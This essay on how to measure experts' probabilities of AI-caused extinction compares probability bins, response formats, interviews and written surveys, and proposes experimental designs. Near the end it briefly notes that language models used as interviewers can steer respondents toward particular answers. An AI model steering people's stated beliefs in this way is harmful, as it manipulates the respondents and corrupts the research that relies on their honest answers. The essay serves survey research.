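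For a rare event, a few such answers can badly distort the mean. If 95 of 100 respondents average 5% and the other five write 50% because they have no idea, the mean rises to 7.25%, while the median barely changes. An analyst shouldn't delete the 50s, because some people believe that extinction is about as likely as not. In the dementia study by Giustinelli and colleagues, people who said 50% were hardly more likely than others to switch to a range afterwards. An interviewer can distinguish these two groups by asking, "Would you be surprised if someone who knew much more than you said 5%?" Someone who meant "no idea" has little reason to be surprised, and the interviewer should record that answer as "doesn't know".

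### Seven boxes at a Harvard lecture

Surveys often ask respondents to pick from a set of ranges, called bins, instead of giving their own number. The researcher chooses the bins in advance, whereas Hilton chose both ends of his 1–10% range himself. A respondent who ticks "5–20%" may have exactly 8% in mind, or may have no number in mind at all.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of the audience at a roughly hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026. The lecturer was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote the paper with the physicist Greg Kestin, who moderated the discussion. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after the event. They chose one of seven labelled bins for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.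 The lowest was "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)", the middle one was "40–60% (roughly a coin flip)" and the highest was "Above 95% (near certain)".

To calculate averages, Kestin and Soares replaced each bin with its midpoint: 2.5%, 12.5%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 87.5% or 97.5%. The mean rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it, and the median from 50% to 70%. The median could only move from one midpoint to another, so 20 points was the smallest possible rise from 50%.

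Because each answer is counted as the midpoint of its bin, a person's move from 39% to 41% counts as a rise of 20 points, while a move from 21% to 39% counts as no change. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the bins limited how finely they could measure changes. The direction of change is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the midpoints. Of the 35 people who switched bins, 29 moved up and six moved down. Kestin and Soares also warn that people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker afterwards, although the poll was anonymous.

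These bins would have hidden nearly everything the institute's experiment revealed. The AI experts' 3%, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the graduates' 1 in 30 million all fall in the lowest bin and would have been counted as 2.5%. The other six bins all start at or above 5%, the median answer of the surveyed AI researchers. The middle bin, 40–60%, is also an easy choice for people who have no idea, and it contained the median answer before the lecture. Respondents also rated their confidence, from "pure guess" upwards, so the organisers could check whether people who chose the middle bin were less sure than the rest.

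Answers in the survey seemed more stable among people who had heard more about the subject. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little, 60% chose a higher bin after the event, compared with 39% of those with moderate knowledge and 22% of those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight stayed in the same bin and two moved down. This fits the expectation that people with settled opinions are harder to shift, but ten people is a very small sample, and hearing an hour of argument is different from being given a new response format.

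### Asking in two formats

An interviewer can check whether the response format affects each expert's answer by asking for the probability in two formats. Suppose a researcher first says 2%. Later in the conversation, the interviewer asks her to complete the sentence "There is a 1 in … chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2100", and she says 1 in 1,000. The interviewer then shows her both answers in both formats (2% is 1 in 50, and 1 in 1,000 is 0.1%) and asks which is closer to what she thinks, without suggesting that either is better.

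Her explanation is more useful than the correction. If she says that 2% was the smallest number that seemed normal to give, 0.1% is probably the better record of her opinion. She may instead say that "1 in 1,000" sounded suitably rare, and that she would defend 1 in 50. Or she may have no preference between them. The interviewer should write down both first answers, the order in which he asked for them, and her final answer if she has one. If she has none, he can record "0.1–2%, depending on the format", but he shouldn't present this as a range she offered, because it describes how her answers varied.

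If an expert answers 2% when asked for a percentage and 0.1% when asked in another format, the interviewer should not just average the two. The arithmetic mean is 1.05%, which mostly reflects the percentage answer, and the geometric mean is about 0.45%, but the expert gave neither number. A study of many experts can report a separate median for each format so that readers can see how far apart they are.

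Other details need care too:

- Half the experts should start with percentages and half with "1 in X", because the first number may influence the second.
- If the interviewer shows comparison events, the list should run from common to very rare. When an expert picks the rarest one, he should ask whether she means that probability or just "as low as your list goes".
- An expert who finds "1 in X" hard to fill in can start with the order of magnitude, by choosing between "1 in 10 to 1 in 100" and "1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000", and narrow it down from there.
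- For an expert above 50%, he can ask for the chance of survival as "1 in X" instead. Someone who gives extinction 90% will find "a 1 in 10 chance that we survive" easy to say.

### What repeated interviews would show

When an expert gives two different answers in one conversation, we can't tell whether the format changed the answer or the expert was just wavering, as Rohin Shah expected to do in his own answer. To measure both effects, researchers would have to interview the same experts twice, several weeks apart, keeping the format the same for a randomly chosen half and switching it for the other half.

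If answers typically changed by a factor of two in both groups, the experts would have fairly stable beliefs and the format would matter little. If they changed by a factor of two in the first group and 50 in the second, the experts would be consistent only within a single format. If they changed by a factor of 50 in both groups, most of the experts would have no settled probability that a format could distort. The 600,000-fold drop among the graduates is too large to be explained by unstable beliefs, but the effect on experts could be small enough that only this comparison would detect it.

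The first group could look too consistent because experts remember their earlier answer, and "5%" is easy to remember. At the second session, the interviewer can ask experts what they said last time and separately analyse the answers of those who remember. News about AI between the sessions would affect both groups alike, so it wouldn't bias the comparison.

To learn which format brings people closer to the truth, researchers need rare events whose probability is already known, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Repeated interviews can't show this, because people could give the same wrong answer each time. Karger said in 2024 that a project led by Pavel Atanasov was comparing formats on questions that can be scored. After a few hundred people had made forecasts, some formats seemed to be more accurate than others, but Karger didn't know whether that would hold up with more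 data.

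## Interviews compared with written surveys

An interviewer can notice that an expert has misunderstood a question, so it is natural to expect better judgements from interviews than from forms that experts fill in alone. In a master's thesis at the University of Massachusetts, *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?*, Cruickshank (2018) predicted that people in an interview would be more accurate and less overconfident than people online. She also expected them to do less satisficing, which means giving an answer just good enough to move on to the next question.

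### A controlled test with students

Cruickshank and colleagues tested these predictions by randomly assigning students to an interview or an online form. They interviewed 39 students, using the five phases of the encoding interview, and 34 completed the form. The students stood in for experts on things they knew about, such as the wait for a library elevator or the audience for the new season of *Game of Thrones*. For nearly all of the 20 questions, they gave a median and a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. The researchers then waited until the true values were known.

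The researchers could compare the two groups on only seven of the 20 questions. On eight of the others, the true value lay outside the scale that the online tool first displayed. Students could extend the scale, but the numbers already on it were a strong anchor. Four of these eight questions also asked for an answer in minutes when the true value was less than four minutes. The software failed on two more questions, the researchers had worded one differently for the two groups, and they never obtained the true value for the last two.

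Ten of the 13 failures came from the online tool. These problems did not arise in the interviews because the interviewer let students answer in whatever units they liked and showed them no scale.

On the seven remaining questions, the two groups did about equally well. The true value fell outside the student's range 51% of the time online and 55% of the time in interviews. Both groups were badly overconfident, since well-calibrated people would miss only 10% of the time. The average range was 0.86 times the median online and 0.82 times the median in interviews. Neither difference was statistically significant, and nor was the difference in overall accuracy. (The manuscript prints a p-value of 0.031 for the first comparison, which would normally count as significant, but the test statistic beside it implies about 0.31.)

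Cruickshank and colleagues also report significant differences in accuracy on three individual questions. Interviews were more accurate on basketball attendance and on a YouTube question that required some calculation. The form was more accurate on *Game of Thrones*, where online students had an interactive chart. But the basketball result (p = 0.0081) narrowly misses the threshold of 0.0071 that the researchers set to allow for testing seven questions, so only the YouTube and *Game of Thrones* differences remain significant.

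With a sample of 73 students, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. They calculate that, on a single question, they had a 68% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (conventionally half a standard deviation) at a lenient significance level of 0.10. At the stricter threshold of 0.0071, the chance falls to about 26%.

The seven questions together produced 503 answers, but from only 73 people. A student who is overconfident about elevators is probably overconfident about films too, so her seven answers provide less information than answers from seven different students would. Even if all the answers were independent, the data would be consistent with interviews having a miss rate anywhere from about five percentage points lower than the form's to about 13 points higher. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that interviews have no large advantage over an online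 form that works, but it can't rule out a modest advantage for either method.

The failed questions may matter more for extinction than the successful ones. Cruickshank and colleagues were most worried that analysts might have accepted the faulty online answers if nobody had known the true values, and nobody will ever know the true value for extinction. A researcher who believes the probability is 10%, and is used to writing probabilities as numbers between 0 and 1, might type "0.1" into a box that expects a percentage. The survey would then record 0.1%, a hundredth of what she meant. An interviewer would probably ask whether she meant 0.1%. A form could also catch the error by displaying "You entered 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. Is that what you meant?", but only if its designer had foreseen the problem.

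### Energy experts in 16 studies

Experts seem to express more uncertainty in interviews than in written surveys. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts’ Confidence* (Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini, 2017) pooled 16 elicitations in which 169 experts estimated what five energy technologies would cost in 2030. It measured uncertainty as the gap between an expert's 10th and 90th percentiles, divided by the expert's median. After adjusting for the technology, the expert's employer and region, and the assumed level of research funding, it found that this measure was 33% higher in person than online or by post. For example, if an expert who answers online gives a median of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and a gap of 6 cents, a similar expert with the same median would give a gap of about 8 cents in an interview.

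Experts may give wider ranges in interviews than in written surveys because interviewers push them to consider more possibilities. Nemet and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that experts who agree to an interview may already have a broader view of the uncertainty and would have given wide ranges on a form too.

Each of the 16 studies also used only one mode. Suppose one team interviews experts and asks them to imagine a technical breakthrough before they give any numbers, while another team sends out a form without that request. If the first team gets wider ranges, the cause could be the interview or the request. Analysts can adjust for recorded differences, such as an expert's employer, but not for every difference in the teams' wording, background material and skill. Having 169 experts doesn't help much, because mode varies only between studies, which leaves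 16 cases to compare. Nemet and colleagues calculated the published margins of error at the level of experts and types of technology, so those margins probably make the 33% look more certain than it is.

The wider ranges were also not clearly better. Experts are often overconfident, which is a good reason for wider ranges, but nobody can check these ranges until 2030. The students' ranges were far too narrow in both interviews and written surveys, and interviewing did not widen them.

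Baker, Bosetti and colleagues (2014), in *Facing the Experts*, had already compared interviews with a web survey about carbon capture, a technology for trapping carbon dioxide from power plants. The two modes gave different results, but the paper found no clear indication of which was preferable. It called for controlled experiments, and two of the team, Erin Baker and Karen Jenni, later worked on the student test. Even in ordinary opinion research, chances to compare modes experimentally across many questions and settings are rare, according to Verdoes in *You Get How You Ask For*, a paper on the European Social Survey.

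These three studies compare estimates of quantities, such as costs and waiting times, which limits what we can learn from them about extinction. An expert who thinks of more possibilities for a quantity will usually widen her range. When she judges the probability of a single event, her number rises if she thinks of more ways it could happen and falls if she thinks of more ways to prevent it. In the energy studies, the ranges widened because the best cases became more optimistic, not because the worst cases became worse, so the interviews seem to have made experts think of breakthroughs more than obstacles. An AI researcher who thinks harder about breakthroughs might imagine more powerful systems, or better ways to control them. We therefore can't predict from the energy results whether an interview would raise or lower her probability of extinction.

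### AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers

The main written evidence on extinction comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, the team emailed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people responded, a rate of 15%. The team had first offered $50 to one small pilot group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded much more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone.

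*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports results for three versions of the extinction question. All three combined extinction with severe disempowerment, and each respondent was randomly assigned one.

| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no deadline | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
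| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The second version should have produced lower answers than the other version without a deadline, because losing control of advanced AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction. Deliberate misuse is another. Respondents nevertheless gave the narrower event a higher mean and twice the median. With groups this large, chance alone would produce a gap of 3.2 points between the means less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey, with far fewer answers, had a similar gap (20.5% against 15.7%). Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The mean was slightly lower with the deadline, as it should be, although that difference could be due to chance.

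An interviewer could have shown each respondent both versions of the question and asked her to resolve the inconsistency. But interviewing 17 people would not have revealed the inconsistency in the first place, because splitting them among three wordings would leave only five or six people in each group. Written surveys make it easier to compare wordings across larger groups, and everyone given the same version reads exactly the same words.

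The low response rate is a more serious weakness. AI Impacts described the survey only vaguely in its invitations to avoid attracting people because of their views on AI risk. Its researchers also checked whether the people who took part, or who answered particular questions, differed from the rest, and found nothing that would change the results much. These checks are reassuring, but they can't reveal the opinions of people who never replied. If the 15% who responded gave an average probability of 16.2% and the other 85% would have averaged 5%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6.7%. There is no evidence that non-respondents are so much less worried, but a larger sample with the same response rate wouldn't help rule it out.

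The survey also shows how a form can lose information about ranges. When people typed words or symbols into boxes meant for numbers, the researchers deleted the answer unless they thought its meaning was clear. They changed "<20" to 20, for instance, which turned an upper bound into a point estimate. Under this rule, they would probably have deleted "1–10%".

In December 2024 AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (10%). It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the mean answer across the three versions of the extinction question was 18.2%. About 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The researchers think people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey samples from.

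On the general version, the median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubling exaggerates the change. Many people answer 5% or 10% and few answer anything in between, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents answer 10% or higher. A shift of a few percentage points in that share can be enough to cause the jump.

Repeating a question in the same words makes it possible to compare answers across surveys. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys also asked different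 questions.

### Who answers can matter more than how

In February 2026, participants in the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, answered a survey. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 25%, two and a half times the 2024 median for AI researchers in general and five times the 2023 median.

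Both groups answered in writing, so interviewing can't explain the gap between them. Most of the gap probably comes from who was asked, though some may come from differences in wording or from developments in AI between the surveys. People who work on AI risk probably chose that career because they think the risk is high, and they have also spent more time on the arguments. Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk likewise produced much higher averages than the general surveys of AI researchers.

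Comparing a published interview series with a published survey is nearly useless for measuring how interviewing affects answers, because the two may sample different kinds of people. AI Impacts interviewed people already concerned about AI risk for its series on the strength of the evidence. If their average were 20% and the average in a general survey were 10%, we could not conclude that being interviewed doubles people's answers. The same people might have written 25% on a form, in which case the interview would have lowered their answers.

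### What each mode makes easier

| | Interview | Written survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Usually tens of people | Hundreds or thousands |
| Cost of one more answer | An hour or two of an interviewer's time, plus analysis | Little beyond any reward |
| Anonymity | The interviewer normally knows who is speaking | Researchers can separate names from answers |
| Clarification | The expert can ask what a word means | The designer has to foresee the confusion |
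| Interviewer influence | Tone, hints and choice of follow-up can all matter | No interviewer, but the wording can still steer people |
| Time to think | Fixed by the appointment, though silence is allowed | The expert can return later, or rush |
| Ranges | The interviewer can accept one and ask what it means | Only if the form has room for one and suitable follow-ups |

A written survey is better than interviews for estimating an average because it can reach far more people. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, individual answers to the general extinction question had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. With that much disagreement, the mean of 17 interviews has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, compared with about 1.2 points for the mean of 1,321 written answers. The student interviews lasted a median of 90 minutes. At that length, interviewing as many people as took the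 2023 survey would take more than 4,000 hours, not counting scheduling and analysis.

An average is useful only if everyone answered the same question. If a third of respondents count a future with survivors as extinction, a large survey will give a precise average of answers to two different questions. An interviewer can discover and correct this misunderstanding, but if she improvises, she can easily make things worse by explaining the question differently to different people. Interviewers can keep most of the benefit of clarifying the question if they write the likely clarifications in advance and record any others they give.

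Social pressure in an interview can also push answers up or down, depending on the expert and the interviewer. A worried employee may understate her number, while a sceptic talking to an AI safety researcher may overstate his to avoid seeming rude or ignorant. An anonymous form removes much of this pressure if people trust that it is anonymous.

The evidence that people give lower probabilities of extinction in conversation than in writing is only anecdotal. One commenter on an online forum has described doing this. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to International Business Times. However, Coxon was making a case against the companies, and talking to a journalist is different from talking to a researcher who promises confidentiality.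 Neither account shows how common the habit is or how much it changes the numbers.

Some advantages of interviews are smaller than they seem. Cruickshank and colleagues expected online students to write little, but the students gave substantial comments on 94% of the optional questions about their reasoning. The researchers did not find that either group became less accurate towards the end of the session, although the online students finished in a median of 36 minutes. A form can also include a question on whether respondents who type a range had one number in mind, and the next question can depend on their answer.

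Prepared follow-up questions work only for replies the designer expected. Rose Hadshar asked questions that no form would have contained to draw out the anonymous professor's reasons for expecting machines to get better at planning. In 2019 Cruickshank and colleagues speculated that AI might someday make online elicitation as responsive as an interview. Today's language models can ask a follow-up question about an unexpected answer, but they can also steer people toward particular answers. Some researchers may also answer differently when an AI system is asking whether AI will kill everyone. Anyone who uses one for this should first test it against human interviewers.

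### Using both with the same people

Researchers can combine the two methods by having an expert write down her probability in private, talk to an interviewer and then privately write down a revised probability. The first number shows what she thought before the interviewer could influence her. The recording of the interview may show why she changed her mind, and because the second number is also private, she doesn't have to announce the change. The anonymous professor put his figures in writing only after the conversation.

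If a group's average estimate rises from 6% to 9% after the interviews, the researchers can't attribute all three points to the conversation, because people might also have changed their answers just from thinking more about the question. A comparison group could write down a first number, spend the same amount of time going through their own reasons, and then write a second. If their average rises from 6% to 8%, the conversation accounts for only one point of the rise. The researchers could then use the transcripts to help judge whether the interviewer improved the estimates by clearing up a misunderstanding or distorted them by arguing for her own view.

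An expert who writes down a number before the interview may defend it there because she doesn't want to seem inconsistent, even though only she has seen it. Researchers could ask for the number two or three weeks before the interview, so that she remembers it less clearly, or ask only a random half of the experts for a first number and check whether the two halves give different final answers.

Another design starts with a large survey and interviews a random sample of the people who answered. Suppose 1,500 researchers give a mean of 18.3%, and an interviewer then asks 60 of them what they meant. After she explains that only the death of every human being counts, their answers fall by three points on average, and the changes have a standard deviation of 10 points. Subtracting three points from the survey mean gives 15.3%, with a margin of error of about three points. The 60 interviews alone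 would give a margin of about six points, because individual opinions vary much more than the changes do.

This design also reduces the selection problem, because the researchers already have written answers from the people who refuse the interview. If those who refuse gave a mean of 25% in writing and those who accept gave 15%, a report based only on the interviews would understate the group's concern, and the researchers would know roughly by how much.

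Experts can also learn from each other without meeting. The 2025 study in which 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI used the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts rated each risk anonymously, saw their peers' reasoning and revised their answers, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague or to change one's mind. But an expert who has misread the question may never find out unless a peer comments on it.

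*Energy Technology Expert Elicitations for Policy* (Diaz Anadon, Bosetti and colleagues, 2014) discusses combining online tools with in-person group discussions. A discussion may reveal misreadings faster than written comments, though confident speakers can dominate it. Asking each expert privately for a number before and after the discussion would show how far the group had moved.

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to use interviews to prepare the survey, as AI Impacts did with the new questions for its 2023 round. A dozen such interviews might be enough to find out that some people misunderstand which event the extinction question describes, enter 0.1 when they mean 10%, or want to type a range. Cruickshank and colleagues also recommend checking online answers as they arrive, so that researchers can fix a faulty question and recontact the people who have already answered it.

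### An experiment with AI researchers

To find out whether interviews change experts' probabilities of extinction, researchers would have to recruit AI researchers from one list, get each of them to agree to either mode, and only then assign the mode at random. Everyone would judge the same event with the same deadline and receive the same background information. Four groups would make it possible to separate the effect of conversation from the effect of being identified:

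| | Name attached to the number | Number stays anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Written form | She signs the form | She submits it without a name |
| Interview | She tells the interviewer | She types it at the end, and the interviewer never sees it |

If conversation itself raises people's answers, both interview groups should give higher numbers than the groups that fill in forms. If experts play down their fears when others can identify them, both named groups should give lower numbers than the anonymous groups. A difference that appears only when experts have to say their numbers aloud would suggest that the interviewer's presence caused it. In the student test, one person conducted every interview, so nobody can separate the effect of interviewing from the effect of her style. This experiment would need several interviewers, including some who doubt that AI could cause extinction, each randomly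 assigned to experts.

Researchers would also have to follow up with people who drop out. In the student test, 87% of those who booked an interview attended, while 72% of those who received the online link finished. If the least careful people tend to abandon the form, the remaining answers will make forms look better than they are.

An experiment comparing interviews with written forms would need about 330 people in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, if answers vary as much as they did in AI Impacts' survey. That is more than three times as many interviews as Vael Gates conducted. If everyone also gave a private written estimate a few weeks earlier, the researchers could compare changes instead of raw answers. About 120 people in each mode would then be enough, if the earlier and later estimates had a correlation of 0.8.

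The researchers would need more than a difference between the groups to tell which answers were better. They could check whether people had judged the intended event, whether their probabilities for 2060 and 2100 were consistent, and whether they gave similar answers a month later. If interviews did better on all three, they would record opinions more faithfully, though the opinions could still be wrong. The researchers could also ask the same participants to forecast AI developments due within a year, and see which method produces more accurate judgements about checkable events.
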